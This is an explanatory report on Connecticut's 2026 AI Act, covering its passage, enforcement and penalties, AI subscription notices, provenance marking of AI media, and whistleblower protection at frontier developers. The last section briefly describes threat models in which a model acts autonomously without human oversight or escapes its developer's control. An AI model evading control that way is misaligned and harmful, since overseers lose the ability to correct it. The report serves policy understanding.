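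Senator Tony Hwang, a Republican from Fairfield, warned that the bill might create "a roadblock" to business success and innovation. Cicarella, who had been wary of earlier versions, thought the bill would do more good than harm. Senator Saud Anwar, a Democrat from South Windsor, answered the critics by describing a teenage boy who had died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged him. The story strongly supports the companion rules, but it does not address Hwang's complaint, which was more about costs to ordinary employers.

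The Senate approved the bill 32–4. Republicans Sampson, Hwang, Eric Berthel of Watertown and Ryan Fazio of Greenwich voted no, according to Keating's *CT adding artificial intelligence regulations* (2026) in the Hartford Courant. LegiScan's *CT SB00005* (2026) records votes from all 36 senators, so Harding and Martin must have voted for the bill despite their criticisms.

### The House debate

The House took up SB 5 ten days later, on May 1. Majority Leader Jason Rojas called the bill a priority. A spokesperson said the same day that Governor Lamont planned to sign it, so House members could vote for it without defying him.

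Representative Gary Turco, a Democrat from Newington, spent much of the first hour answering questions from David Rutigliano of Trumbull, the committee's senior House Republican. Rutigliano then endorsed the bill, calling it imperfect and a first step. "This isn't overbearing," he said, and he denied that it would stifle innovation.

Other Republicans went further. Joe Hoxha of Bristol did not want to wait for the federal government, regulators or the free market, because he thought too much was at stake for young people. Christie Carpino of Cromwell argued that a no vote would neither protect residents nor help businesses. Like Harding, she wanted the federal government to act, but she did not accept the lack of federal rules as a reason for Connecticut to do nothing.

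Several Republicans said that changes to the bill had met their concerns about small businesses. Keating reports that, according to lawmakers, a small business would not be liable if an outside vendor used AI in hiring. That may have reassured legislators more than the bill's text justified. The business association CBIA told its members in *Senate Passes Sweeping AI Mandates* (2026) that employers remain fully accountable for discriminatory outcomes, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

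Some members still had doubts. Tina Courpas, a Republican from Greenwich, worried that the bill would restrain innovation and make it harder for Connecticut to compete with other states. Bill Buckbee, a Republican from New Milford, doubted that it would work. He said the attempt to protect children "feels more like theater" because the state could do little to regulate the internet. He added that AI had written the questions he asked during the debate.

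Buckbee's objection was harder to answer than the warnings about cost. Hoxha and Carpino explained why the problem was urgent, but that did not show the rules would work. A company outside Connecticut might ignore them, and a teenager might lie about their age. The state has some power over the large companies that most teenagers use, because they do business in Connecticut and the Attorney General can sue them. How much the rules protect children will depend on that enforcement and on whether companies can tell which users are minors.

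The House passed the bill 131–17, with three members absent. Republicans cast all 17 votes against it. Members of both parties voted for it, but it began as a Democratic bill. LegiScan lists more than 60 individual sponsors, and only one, Representative Tom Delnicki, is a Republican.

### The lobbying against the bill as a whole

CBIA's tone had changed since 2025. Its vice president, Chris Davis, told CT Mirror in the spring that the new approach was "more targeted", and the committee's report lists the group among the mixed witnesses rather than the opponents. But after the Senate vote, CBIA criticized the bill for its "costly new compliance obligations". It thought the definition of an employment decision tool could cover résumé screening, scheduling software and performance analytics, and that each covered tool would bring new notices, paperwork and legal risk.

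CBIA's own summary shows that the burden on most of its members is limited. According to the summary, the rules on frontier models, AI companions, AI-generated media and social media are aimed mainly at technology companies, and workers cannot sue under the rules on hiring tools. An ordinary employer mainly has to follow the hiring rules. A small firm that buys screening software will need time to learn what the software does and write a notice, but the notice is far less work than the yearly impact assessments in the original SB 2.

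The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) made a more general case against detailed rules. It testified that if legislators had written two-factor authentication into law, in which a user enters a code as well as a password, they might have blocked the newer and safer passkeys now replacing it. This argument is more persuasive against rules that prescribe a particular technology than against a duty to tell job applicants that software is involved, because that duty can stay the same whatever software the employer buys.

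CCIA also objected that vague definitions would bring customer service chatbots and workplace software under the companion rules. It repeated its objection about common digital tools after the House vote, but the objection was partly out of date by then. The amendment published by the Connecticut General Assembly excludes chatbots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service and productivity, unless they are marketed as companions. The amendment also dropped a duty on large AI developers to "immediately take action" against certain dangers, which CCIA had called unclear. Some ordinary software still falls under other parts of the Act, such as the notice for paid AI subscriptions.

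Brianna January, then a regional director at Chamber of Progress, objected that the bill tried to do so many things at once and called it "kind of a Frankenstein approach". In the House debate, Hoxha used the name Frankenstein for AI itself.

NetChoice's general objections were that parts of the bill violated the constitutional right to free speech or were too vague to be lawful, that the bill added to a patchwork of state laws, and that existing law already addressed many of the same issues. It wanted legislators to pass only the education and workforce programs.

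The claim of duplication drew on a memorandum Tong issued on February 25, which explained that the state's consumer protection, discrimination and privacy laws already applied to AI. Tong still supported SB 5 and said that neither state nor federal law had kept pace with the technology. These positions are compatible because applicants can hardly invoke those laws against a program if nobody has told them about it. NetChoice's stronger argument was that overlapping rules with slightly different wording cause confusion even when they have the same aim.

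NetChoice asserted that many state requirements "directly conflict", but its examples showed only that states use different definitions and thresholds. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) asked Connecticut to see how the laws California and New York had already passed on powerful AI models worked before adding its own.

Maroney replied to the industry's criticism in an interview with Pluribus News. He said the bill was mainly about transparency and disclosure, and many of its requirements came from existing law. The Trump administration wanted to override state AI laws, but he did not think the bill made Connecticut "any more of a target than it already is".

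The description fits the parts that affect most businesses, such as the notices about subscriptions and hiring tools, but it fits the rules for children much less well because those rules restrict what a chatbot or social media feed may do.

The rules for children are also the most vulnerable to NetChoice's constitutional objection. NetChoice said it had already won permanent injunctions against similar age-verification laws in Arkansas, Louisiana and Ohio. Those cases have little bearing on the notices for job applicants.

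On May 6, the last day of the session, NetChoice (2026) wrote to Lamont asking him to veto the bill. It reminded him that his administration had warned a year earlier of a patchwork of state laws, and argued that the Senate's amendment had not fixed the bill's defects. Lamont signed the bill three weeks later.

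## The signed law: when each part applies, who enforces it and what a violation costs

The Public Act gives its signature date as May 27, 2026, but some summaries give other dates. Digital Policy Alert's *AI consumer transparency and minor user protection regulation* gives May 11, the day the bill received its public act number. Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*, a reprint of a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives May 29. It also describes a duty to explain adverse employment decisions, which the Senate had removed in April. Davis Wright Tremaine mistakenly includes this duty too, so both firms were probably working from an earlier text.

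### The timetable

Five of the Act's 39 sections took effect as soon as Lamont approved it. The other 34 follow on five fixed dates.

| Date | Sections | What begins |
|---|---|---|
| May 27, 2026 (from passage) | 16, 28, 29, 32, 35 | Science advisers for legislative leaders; economic planning; a study of AI and jobs; a health care AI competition; the Attorney General's technology fellow |
| July 1, 2026 | 17, 18, 23–25, 27, 31, 34 | AI Academy; working group on AI; training funds; teacher preparation; cooperation between colleges; school curriculum |
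| October 1, 2026 | 1, 2, 7–15, 26, 30, 37, 38 | AI subscriptions; protection for employees of frontier developers; definitions and enforcement rules for employment decision tools; changes to discrimination law; marking of AI-generated media; disclosure of AI-related layoffs; publicity for the AI Academy; state agencies' use of AI |
| January 1, 2027 | 4–6, 19–22 | AI companions; more publicity for the AI Academy |
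| July 1, 2027 | 3, 33, 36 | Sandbox plan; trial of independent verification; state data for AI |
| October 1, 2027 | Duties under 8–10 | Notices about employment decision tools |
| January 1, 2028 | 39 | Social media and minors |

Some of the law's requirements apply to companies later than the sections that contain them take effect. The sections on employment decision tools took effect on October 1, 2026, but employers do not have to give applicants notice until a year later. The section requiring large frontier developers to set up a channel for anonymous reports also took effect in October, but developers have until January 1, 2027, to comply.

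Six days after approving the Act, Lamont signed HB 5222. According to Inside Privacy's *Connecticut Extends AI Regulation to Subscriptions* (2026), written by lawyers at Covington, HB 5222 modified the Act's subscription rule, the first of the business rules. It covers only providers whose generative AI system has more than one million users a month. Wiggin and Dana instead lists two separate subscription rules, one in the Act and one in HB 5222, both in force from October 1, 2026.

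The difference matters most to small companies. A company that sells a picture generator to 50,000 subscribers must still give them a notice if both rules apply, but not if the newer rule replaced the older one.

### Who can bring a case

Private plaintiffs, the Attorney General and the Department of Consumer Protection can normally enforce CUTPA. Four sections of the Act reserve enforcement "solely" to the Attorney General: section 1 on subscriptions, section 5 on the general rules for AI companions, section 12 on employment decision tools and section 15 on AI-generated media. Each also makes CUTPA's section on private suits inapplicable and rules out any private right of action. Taken literally, "solely" excludes the Department of Consumer Protection too, although the department can hold hearings and issue orders in other CUTPA cases.

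These limits apply only to violations of the Act. Tong's February 2026 memorandum, according to Mondaq's *Old Laws, New Tricks*, gave the example of a business that uses AI to advertise a product in a way that misrepresents its price or quality. A customer who lost money because of such advertising could still sue under CUTPA's older ban on deception.

Section 6, which protects minors who use AI companions, is less clear about private suits. Like section 5, it lets only the Attorney General enforce it, but it lacks the two additional sentences in section 5 that bar private suits. Law firms have given conflicting accounts of it. Davis Wright Tremaine told clients in one passage that the rules for minors allow private suits and in another that only the Attorney General can enforce them. DLA Piper (2026) wrote that users, or the parents of minors, could sue within three years for actual and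 punitive damages. The signed Act contains no such clause, but SB 5's first draft allowed similar private suits, so the firm may have relied on an old version.

Wiggin and Dana counts section 6 among the provisions that only the Attorney General can enforce. *SB 5 in Five*, by the data policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reads the companion rules the same way. This is the better reading, because "solely" would mean very little if parents could sue over the same violations. A parent's lawyer could still argue that legislators meant something different in section 6, because they wrote out the full bar on private suits in section 5 and then left most of it out of section 6.

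Section 39, on social media, makes a violation an unfair trade practice under the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA) and does not mention the Attorney General's role in enforcement. The law firm Wiggin and Dana therefore marks it as open to private suits. Social media is the only one of the six technology subjects the firm counts as brought under CUTPA in 2026 for which it finds no limit on such suits. Hunton (2026), another law firm, writes more cautiously that enforcement of the Act rests "primarily" with the Attorney General.

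The difference may be an accident of drafting, since the social media rules came from Lamont's separate bill and became part of SB 5 only in April. Still, if section 39 survives the kind of constitutional challenge that has stopped similar laws elsewhere, a large platform could face lawsuits from users across the state as well as one from Tong.

Despite the open wording, those users would have difficulty suing. CUTPA requires a private plaintiff to show an "ascertainable loss of money or property", and most social media is free. The Connecticut General Assembly's annotated edition of CUTPA includes a ruling that emotional distress does not count as such a loss. Another ruling applies the requirement even to people who seek only a court order. A teenager who lost sleep over a personalized feed, or a parent who sued over a distressing conversation with an AI companion, would probably fail to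 meet this requirement.

However, the loss does not have to be money. In one case, a store refused to sell and install carpeting at the price it had quoted, and the court held that the customer's loss of the contract was enough. Under Section 39, the loss would be clear in at least one situation. The section generally forbids a platform to charge more because a user cannot have a personalized feed, so a family that paid such a surcharge would have lost money and could ask for it back.

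Some parts of the Act are not enforced through the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA). Frontier developers face a separate civil penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, which the Attorney General collects. Sections 13 and 14 amend the state's employment discrimination law. Section 12's bar on private suits does not extend to them, so a worker who suffers discrimination can still bring a complaint under that law. The duty to tell the Labor Department whether layoffs are related to AI and the limits on state agencies' use of AI carry no penalties of their own.

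### What a violation costs

For most of the business rules, the main financial risk is CUTPA's civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each willful violation. Under the statutory definition reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 42-110o. Civil penalties*, a violation is willful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was an unfair or deceptive practice. A company that has never heard of the Act could meet that test, because the Act specifies in advance which conduct is a violation and a business of any size can be expected to check.

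A company that violates an injunction or restraining order under CUTPA faces a much higher penalty of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Justia's *2023 Connecticut General Statutes* (2023).

Suppose that in 2028 a Hartford insurer uses a program to rank 400 job applicants and sends none of them the required notice. If a court treats each missing notice as a willful violation, the maximum penalty is 400 × $5,000, or $2 million. If the court orders the insurer to send notices and the insurer then fails to notify another 20 applicants, those violations could add $500,000, at $25,000 each.

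The Act does not define how to count violations, and the maximum penalty depends heavily on the count. The state could argue that the insurer owed each applicant a notice, so each omission is a separate violation. The insurer could argue that it made one mistake when it set up its hiring process, which would reduce the first penalty to $5,000. The state's argument fits the text better, since section 10 requires the employer to notify "such employee or applicant" before the decision about that person. But both figures are maximums, and a judge could impose far less.

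According to the notes in the official edition of CUTPA, the state can base such a case on a single act of misconduct and has to meet only the ordinary civil standard of proof, even when the claim involves willful conduct. Courts have also held the owner and president of a business personally liable for unfair conduct on its behalf.

The ordinary CUTPA maximum for breaking the companion rules is $5,000 per violation, down from $25,000 in SB 5's first draft. Even $25,000 would matter to a large AI company only if a court counted each affected user or conversation as a separate violation. Such a company may worry more about a court order to change its product than about the penalty.

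### A cure period of three months

Under section 12, the Attorney General can send an employer or a developer of employment decision tools a notice of violation before the state sues, if the violation can be cured. The recipient then has 60 days to fix it. This applies to violations that occur on or before December 31, 2027.

Section 12 took effect on October 1, 2026, so the cure period appears to last 15 months. The notice duties cover only tools that employers deploy on or after October 1, 2027, so employers have no notices to send during the first 12 of those months. An employer can therefore break the notice rules and still qualify for a cure only in the last 92 days, from October 1 through December 31, 2027.

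Whether the 60-day correction period applies depends on the date of the violation, even if the Attorney General discovers it later. An employer that failed to notify an applicant on December 20, 2027, and received the Attorney General's letter on January 10, 2028, would have until March 10 to correct the problem. If the failure had occurred on January 2, 2028, the employer would have no right to ask for the 60 days.

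Even during the three months, the Attorney General may offer a chance to cure a violation but does not have to. SB 2 of 2025 was more lenient because its one-year grace period was mandatory, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's analysis (2025). Wiggin and Dana reads section 12 as a sign that legislators expected enforcement to start cooperatively. That is plausible for hiring, but the Act has no cure period for subscriptions, AI companions, AI-generated media or social media.

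An employer also probably cannot fully cure a missing notice. A late notice can tell a rejected applicant that a program was involved, but the applicant should have been told before the decision. The Attorney General will have to decide whether correcting the process for future applicants is enough.

### The Attorney General's means

The Act gives Attorney General Tong's office a great deal of work but appropriates no money for enforcement and creates no new unit. The only help it adds is a technology fellow, whom the Attorney General appoints in partnership with a nonprofit organization and "within available appropriations", meaning with money the office already has. The fellow helps the office learn about AI, cybersecurity and data privacy, and advises on proposed legislation and on education and enforcement materials. The program ends on June 30, 2029, 18 months after the social media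 rules begin.

In 2026 the legislature also gave the office sole responsibility for enforcing a ban on some uses of personal data to set prices, and for enforcing limits on how doctors and veterinarians promote outside financing to their customers. One fellow could help lawyers understand how a chatbot works, but could hardly monitor every company under these laws.

The office has strong legal powers but limited staff. Under CUTPA it can demand records, compel testimony and enter business premises. It can also accept a company's written promise to stop a practice. If the company breaks the promise, the violation automatically counts as willful.

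These powers are most useful once the office knows whom to investigate, and some violations are much easier to find than others. An investigator can buy an AI subscription and see whether the notice appears. Operators of AI companions must post their suicide prevention protocols online, and from March 2028 social media platforms must publish yearly figures on their users. But the public can't see when an employer fails to give a hiring notice, so the office will depend on employees, unions or software vendors to report the employer.

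### Guidance and changes since the signing

Attorney General Tong issued public guidance on September 16, 2026, two weeks before the first business rules took effect. The guidance, *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026), covers both the Act and SB 4, the new privacy law. It tells consumers that they will have additional rights from October 1, 2026, and lists the Act's protections for children who use chatbots and for workers.

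Of the Act's provisions on the list, only the changes to discrimination law applied from October 1, 2026. The chatbot rules begin on January 1, 2027, and the employment notices on October 1, 2027. The guidance leaves out the rules on subscriptions, frontier developers and AI-generated media, which also began on October 1, 2026. It describes the self-harm protocol as a duty of companies that offer chatbots to children, but the Act requires one for users of every age.

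The guidance explains what parents can expect from a chatbot company, but a parent who relied on it could easily complain three months too early. It gives companies little beyond what is already in the Act, since it does not explain how the office will count violations, when it will offer companies a chance to cure them or whether it thinks parents can sue under section 6.

No enforcement action under the Act appears to have made the news by early December 2026. That is weak evidence about how strictly Tong will enforce it, because the first business rules had been in effect for only two months and an investigation can take much longer.

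The legislature may change the Act before all of it applies. A working group created by the Act must report by February 1, 2027, early in the next session. Its tasks include proposing further AI legislation and recommending whether to create a special court for technology cases. The session runs until early June, so legislators could revise the employment notice requirements before October 2027 and, before 2028, settle who may sue over social media.

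## AI subscriptions and the marking of AI-generated media, from October 2026

The subscription rule that took effect on October 1, 2026, comes from a later law that replaced the Act's own rule before it applied. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the signed version of HB 5222, repeals section 1 of the Act and contains a narrower rule in its own section 46. LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026) records that the House passed HB 5222 by 145–5 on May 5 and the Senate by 35–1 the next day. Section 1 was law only for the six days between Lamont's signatures on the two bills.

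Wiggin and Dana was therefore wrong to list two subscription rules, and the company with 50,000 subscribers to its picture generator does not have to give them notice. Several other summaries still describe the repealed text, including Davis Polk's *Connecticut's AI Legislation Part 3* (2026), which says the rule is apparently the first state law aimed at AI subscriptions.

### Which subscriptions count

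The new rule keeps the contents of the notice almost unchanged but applies to far fewer companies.

| | Section 1 of the Act (repealed) | Section 46 of Public Act 26-100 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Anything that uses AI | A system that generates images, audio or video |
| Size | No minimum | More than one million users a month |
| Seller | Anyone who provides the product | A company that both produces the system and sells it |
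| Customer | Any Connecticut resident | A Connecticut resident acting outside work |

Whether a customer is protected depends on the purpose of the purchase, because the definition of "consumer" comes from the state's privacy law. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) explains that the definition excludes anyone acting in a commercial or employment context. A freelance designer in New Haven who pays for an image generator to serve clients is therefore not protected, but someone who buys the same plan to make birthday cards is.

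The rule also may not cover a company that builds a paid app on another company's model. The app company sells the subscription but arguably did not produce the system, and the model's maker has no subscription with the customer. The old rule would have covered the app company.

The rule covers chatbots that also make pictures, but it is less clear whether it covers those that only write text. The definition begins with technology that generates "images, audio or video", which would exclude text-only chatbots. But it then includes "any system utilizing deep learning, natural language processing" or similar techniques, and the notice must cover limits on tokens, the word fragments companies use to meter text. Legislators therefore probably had chatbots in mind, though the seller of a text-only product could argue that the second half of the definition only gives examples of the first.

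### What the seller must disclose

Before taking the first payment, the provider must give the customer a written notice of the subscription's key terms and get the customer's written acceptance. The notice must contain enough information for a reasonable consumer to decide whether to buy.

The notice must set out any limits the company may impose on quantity, such as a cap on images, or on quality, such as a switch to a weaker model after heavy use. It must include limits that depend on the customer's conduct. It must also state whether the company has discretion to remove a feature, provide less of it or make it worse.

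According to Subscription Insider's *Connecticut Requires Written Acceptance for Certain AI Subscription Renewals* (2026), the law does not require a particular screen or button for written acceptance, so a ticked box beside the terms would probably be enough. Inside Privacy notes that the definition of a subscription does not seem limited to plans that renew automatically. A prepaid block of image credits might therefore count.

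At renewal, the company must disclose only new or changed limits and any new or changed discretion to reduce the service. Someone who subscribed before October 2026 and whose terms stay the same may therefore never receive the full disclosure that a new customer gets.

The rule is less clear about how often a customer must accept. A company may not collect a renewal fee unless it has given notice and the customer has accepted. A strict reading would require a monthly subscriber to accept the terms twelve times a year. A company could argue that an acceptance from November still counts in December if nothing has changed. This reading is more practical and fits the renewal notice, which only has to list changes, but the text does not settle the question.

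### A message cap lowered in the middle of the month

Suppose a Hartford resident pays $20 on November 1 for a month's use of a chatbot that also makes pictures and has several million users. The notice gives a cap of 100 messages a day, but on November 16 the company lowers it to 50. The customer expected up to 3,000 messages in November and can now send at most 2,250, a quarter fewer, for the same $20.

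The rule does not forbid the cut or require a warning on November 16. Its duties apply when a company starts a subscription, renews one or collects a fee. Whether the company complied depends on the notice it gave on November 1:

- If the notice disclosed that the company could lower the cap at its discretion, the company has complied.
- If the terms gave the company that power but the notice left it out, the notice was incomplete and the Attorney General could sue.
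- If the terms gave the company no such power, the customer may have an ordinary claim for breach of contract.

On December 1 the company should disclose the lower cap and get the customer's acceptance before it charges another $20. The wording covers limits from the preceding term that "have been modified for the subscription renewal term", so the company might argue that the cap was already 50 in late November and did not change on December 1. If a court accepted this, a company could avoid the renewal notice by making every change a day before renewal. It makes more sense to compare the cap the customer accepted with the cap for the new month.

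A customer who paid for an annual plan on November 1 would not be entitled to a notice about the cut until the following November, more than eleven months after it happened.

If a provider changes limits or features after a customer signs up, the law places obligations on it only when the subscription comes up for renewal. PYMNTS's *Connecticut Makes AI's Fine Print a Consumer Protection Issue* (2026) omits this condition, though it explains that changes between renewals are likely because companies release new models, adjust computing capacity and reorganize prices. Connecticut House Democrats' *SB 5* describes the aim more accurately as helping consumers understand limits and changes "before they pay or renew".

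The rule also gives companies a reason to reserve as much discretion as they can. A sentence stating that the company may change usage limits at any time would satisfy the part of the rule about discretion, but the customer would still not know how much service $20 will buy next week. A dissatisfied customer may get more help from the state's general protections against automatic renewals, which Lockhart (2026) reported in July in *'Click to cancel' rule now protects CT consumers from auto-renewal*.

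### The lawsuit over Claude's usage limits

A lawsuit against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how hard it can be to describe a usage limit clearly. Karl Kahn of Washington, D.C., sued in June 2026 over two Claude subscriptions that cost $100 and $200 a month. According to PYMNTS's *Connecticut Requires AI Companies to Disclose Subscription Limits*, the plans promised five and 20 times the usage of the cheaper Pro plan. Kahn alleges that the real limits were lower and almost impossible to work out, and that one five-hour session used 15% of a week's allowance. In his complaint, *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026), he calls the company's website "a black box" on how it calculates usage.

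These are one customer's allegations. The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage* noted that they were unproven, that no court had certified a class, and that Anthropic had openly introduced weekly limits in 2025. Anthropic declined to comment.

Connecticut's rule could help a state resident with the same complaint as Kahn. "Twenty times Pro" means little to a customer who does not know Pro's limit, and the state could argue that a notice with only the multiple does not give a reasonable consumer enough information to decide. The rule would not help Kahn, who lives elsewhere and bought the larger plan for heavy coding, which may count as work.

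A short question costs companies far less than a long coding session, so a fixed number of messages would be a poor measure of use. PYMNTS reported that one heavy session on a $200 plan can use computing worth $600 to $1,500 at the rates developers pay. The rule lets companies choose the unit, so a notice could give a range or worked examples instead.

### Who must mark images, audio and video

HB 5222 left section 15 of the Act in force. That section requires companies to put provenance data, which record a file's origin and any changes to it, into the media that their AI systems produce. It covers only public image, audio and video generators with more than one million users a month, counting users outside Connecticut.

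The rule does not cover text, so a scammer's AI-written email needs no mark. An AI-generated voice reading that email aloud does need one if a large enough system generated the voice.

The duty covers media that the system creates or "materially alters". The company need not mark a user's photograph of a town meeting if the system only brightens it, but must mark it if the system adds a person. The Connecticut General Assembly lists cropping, filters and resizing among the minor changes, but only if they do not significantly change the content or meaning that a viewer perceives. Cropping one of two debaters out of a photograph could therefore count as a material alteration.

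The marking requirement does not apply to sales or licenses between businesses, to products that offer only video games or interactive experiences, or to systems that people use only to enlarge, clean up or compress files. An advertising agency that licenses a generator under a business contract can therefore make an unmarked commercial for the public. Companies also don't have to reveal trade secrets or include information that identifies a person, so the data can show which system made a picture without naming the user who asked for it.

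The company's two main duties are to include the data to the extent that is "commercially and technically reasonable", and to use methods that meet the same test to make the data hard to tamper with, remove or separate from the file. Davis Wright Tremaine summarizes the first duty as applying where "technically feasible", which omits the commercial half of the test. Under the full test, a company could admit that a method works but argue that it costs too much.

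The section binds only the maker of the generator. A user who deletes the data does not violate it, and neither does a social media platform that discards the data when it processes an upload.

### How a signed manifest works

As an example of a reasonable method, the Act names the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe and Microsoft. The standard attaches a record called a manifest to a file, such as an AI-generated picture of a flooded street in Hartford.

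1. The generator writes a set of statements about the picture, for example that an AI system created it.
2. It computes a hash, a short string of characters derived from the picture's data, and puts it in the manifest. Changing even one pixel would produce a different hash, so the manifest matches only this version of the picture.
3. The company signs the manifest with a secret cryptographic key, and the generator stores the signed manifest in the file.
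4. A viewer opens the file in software that supports the standard. The software computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest. It also checks the signature against a certificate that identifies the signer.

If someone paints a boat into the picture with ordinary software, the two hashes no longer match. If someone rewrites the manifest to list a camera as the picture's source, the signature check fails. Editing software that supports the standard can record a change by adding a new manifest and keeping the old one in the file's history.

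A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed the file since. A dishonest signer can still attach a false statement to a picture, so the software also needs a list of signers it has reason to trust.

### Screenshots, uploads and invisible watermarks

The standard is much better at exposing tampering than at preventing removal of the manifest. The manifest is separate from the visible picture, so a person can delete it without changing how the picture looks. A screenshot creates a new file without the manifest, and a platform that compresses uploads may drop it even when no one means to hide anything.

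To add an invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, the generator makes changes to the pixels or sound that are too small for people to notice but that a matching detector can find. The Act's definition of provenance data includes data embedded in the content itself, so a company can use a watermark with a manifest or instead of one.

| What happens to the picture | Signed manifest | Invisible watermark |
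|---|---|---|
| A platform removes the file's metadata | Lost | Usually survives |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost | Often survives |
| Someone edits a small part with ordinary software | Lost, or no longer matches | Often survives |
| Someone tries to remove the mark | Easy to delete | Harder, but noise or redrawing by another AI model can destroy it |

The watermark also has drawbacks. It holds much less information than a manifest, and a detector can make mistakes because it estimates how likely it is that a pattern is present. The public may not have access to the detector, but section 15 requires the data to let a consumer assess whether the company's system made the picture. A watermark that only the company can read would not do this.

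Companies can combine the two methods by having the watermark carry an identifier that links to a stored copy of the manifest. If a screenshot loses the manifest, software can then use the watermark to find the copy. Since the Act calls for data that are difficult to remove, the state could argue that a large company should use both methods and that a manifest alone is not enough. The company could reply that it used the standard named in the Act. Section 15 does not specify whether following that standard is always sufficient.

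The C2PA standard is most useful when a publisher wants people to know where a file came from. A newspaper can sign its photographs so that readers can check whether a copy is genuine. Nobody can forge that signature by deleting data, so the standard remains useful even if many copies lose their manifests. But section 15 uses the standard to identify AI-generated media, and a person who wants to pass off the flooded street as real has a reason to delete the manifest and could also choose a generator with fewer than a million users. A missing mark is therefore no evidence that a picture is real, and the rule will help most with pictures that people share without meaning to deceive.

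### California's detection tool

Even when the data survive, consumers need a way to read them, and Connecticut does not require companies to provide one. A company that uses the C2PA standard can rely on public software, but consumers have to know it exists and find it.

California's AI Transparency Act goes further. The California Legislature's *AB 853* describes its requirement that generators with more than one million monthly visitors or users offer a free detection tool. A person can submit an image, video or recording to find out whether that company's system created or altered it, and the tool must show any system provenance data it finds. According to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025), AB 853 delayed the law's start from January 1 to August 2, 2026, which was still two months before Connecticut's requirement took effect.

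The two laws cover many of the same companies, so Connecticut residents may benefit from detection tools built for California if the companies offer them nationwide. Someone who finds a suspicious picture may still have to try several tools, because California requires each company's tool to detect only content made by that company's own system.

California also addresses the loss of provenance data on social media. From January 1, 2027, large platforms must detect standard provenance data and show users whether AI made or altered the content. According to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), they must let users view or download the data instead of removing it. The amendment also covers makers of cameras and recording devices, and some of the law's duties do not begin until 2028, according to National Law Review. Connecticut has only asked its working group to propose a signal for synthetic content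 on social media. Until the state adopts a rule, a platform can remove the mark from the Hartford picture without violating section 15, even though the company that made the picture had to include it.

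## Protection for employees of frontier AI developers, from October 2026

Section 2 of the Act also took effect on October 1, 2026, but it covers far fewer companies than the rules on subscriptions and media. It protects people who work for developers of the most powerful AI models when they report a danger of mass death or enormous damage. The General Law Committee's report explains that these models could help people who want to cause a catastrophe, and that employees who see the danger should be able to report it without fear.

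### Which companies the section reaches

A "frontier developer" is anyone doing business in Connecticut who trains, or intends to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many, and 100,000 such chips would take just under 12 days.

The count includes operations used for later work on the model, such as fine-tuning. If a company used 0.8 × 10^26 operations for the original training and 0.3 × 10^26 to improve the model afterward, its total of 1.1 × 10^26 would exceed the threshold. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out the same effect in New York's law, whose counting method is nearly the same.

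A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its parent, subsidiaries and sister companies, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the last calendar year. A small laboratory can therefore meet the definition because of its owner's revenue.

The Act does not name the companies it covers. New York's law uses the same two thresholds, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers that must register there. Google, Meta and xAI probably qualify too, though companies seldom publish how much computing power they use. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the legal research institute LawAI, counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one, but that count is out of date.

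The Connecticut AI Alliance, a consortium of colleges and their partners, asked the committee to make sure the definition did not cover universities or small startups. The Act does not exempt them, but almost no university could afford a training run of this size.

Section 2 does not define "doing business in the state". A company that sells subscriptions to Connecticut residents probably meets the test even if it has no office there. The section is less clear about which of the company's employees it protects. The committee's version required notices only in workplaces in Connecticut, while the signed text refers to "any workplace" the developer maintains. Read literally, that phrase includes an office in San Francisco. The company could object that Connecticut has no authority over employment in California. If the courts agreed, the section would mainly protect people who work in Connecticut,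 including those who work from home. Few of these companies' safety staff are likely to work there.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The special protection applies only to reports about a "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that one of these models will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property damage or loss of over $1 billion. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. The harm must come from a single incident, and by one of two routes:

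- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, such as the contents of a chemistry textbook. The second is risk from lawful federal activity. The third is risk from combining a model with other software, if the model did not materially increase the danger.

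Connecticut Voices for Children told the committee that the threshold was extremely high and asked it to add lower tiers of risk. LawAI similarly criticizes California's law, which uses the same numbers, because an employee can rarely calculate how many people a new model might harm and the wording suggests that a risk of 49 deaths is not serious enough. LawAI also notes that hundreds of deaths might not qualify if they happened at different times and in different ways.

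The second route leaves out attacks that a person directs. If a criminal used a model to shut down hospital computers and 200 patients died, the definition would not cover the case because the model did not act autonomously. The signed Act also defines a cyberattack more narrowly than the committee did. The model must both gain unauthorized access and impair data or a system, whereas the committee's text also covered maliciously collecting information. Secretly copying files might still count as theft.

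The California and New York laws include a third route to harm, in which the model evades the control of its developer or user. The April 2 analysis by the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research shows that SB 5 included it too, but the Senate's amendment removed it. CBIA's *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026) still listed loss of control among the dangers employees could report. Under the signed Act, the special protection covers employees who report a loss of control only if it could lead to harm by one of the two remaining routes. The omission matters most when a model that has escaped control might cause a disaster by accident, because an accident would not count as murder or theft.

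### Who is a covered employee

Only a "covered employee" has the special protection. This is someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing at least one of four risks:

- theft of or tampering with the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) that causes injury or property damage
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
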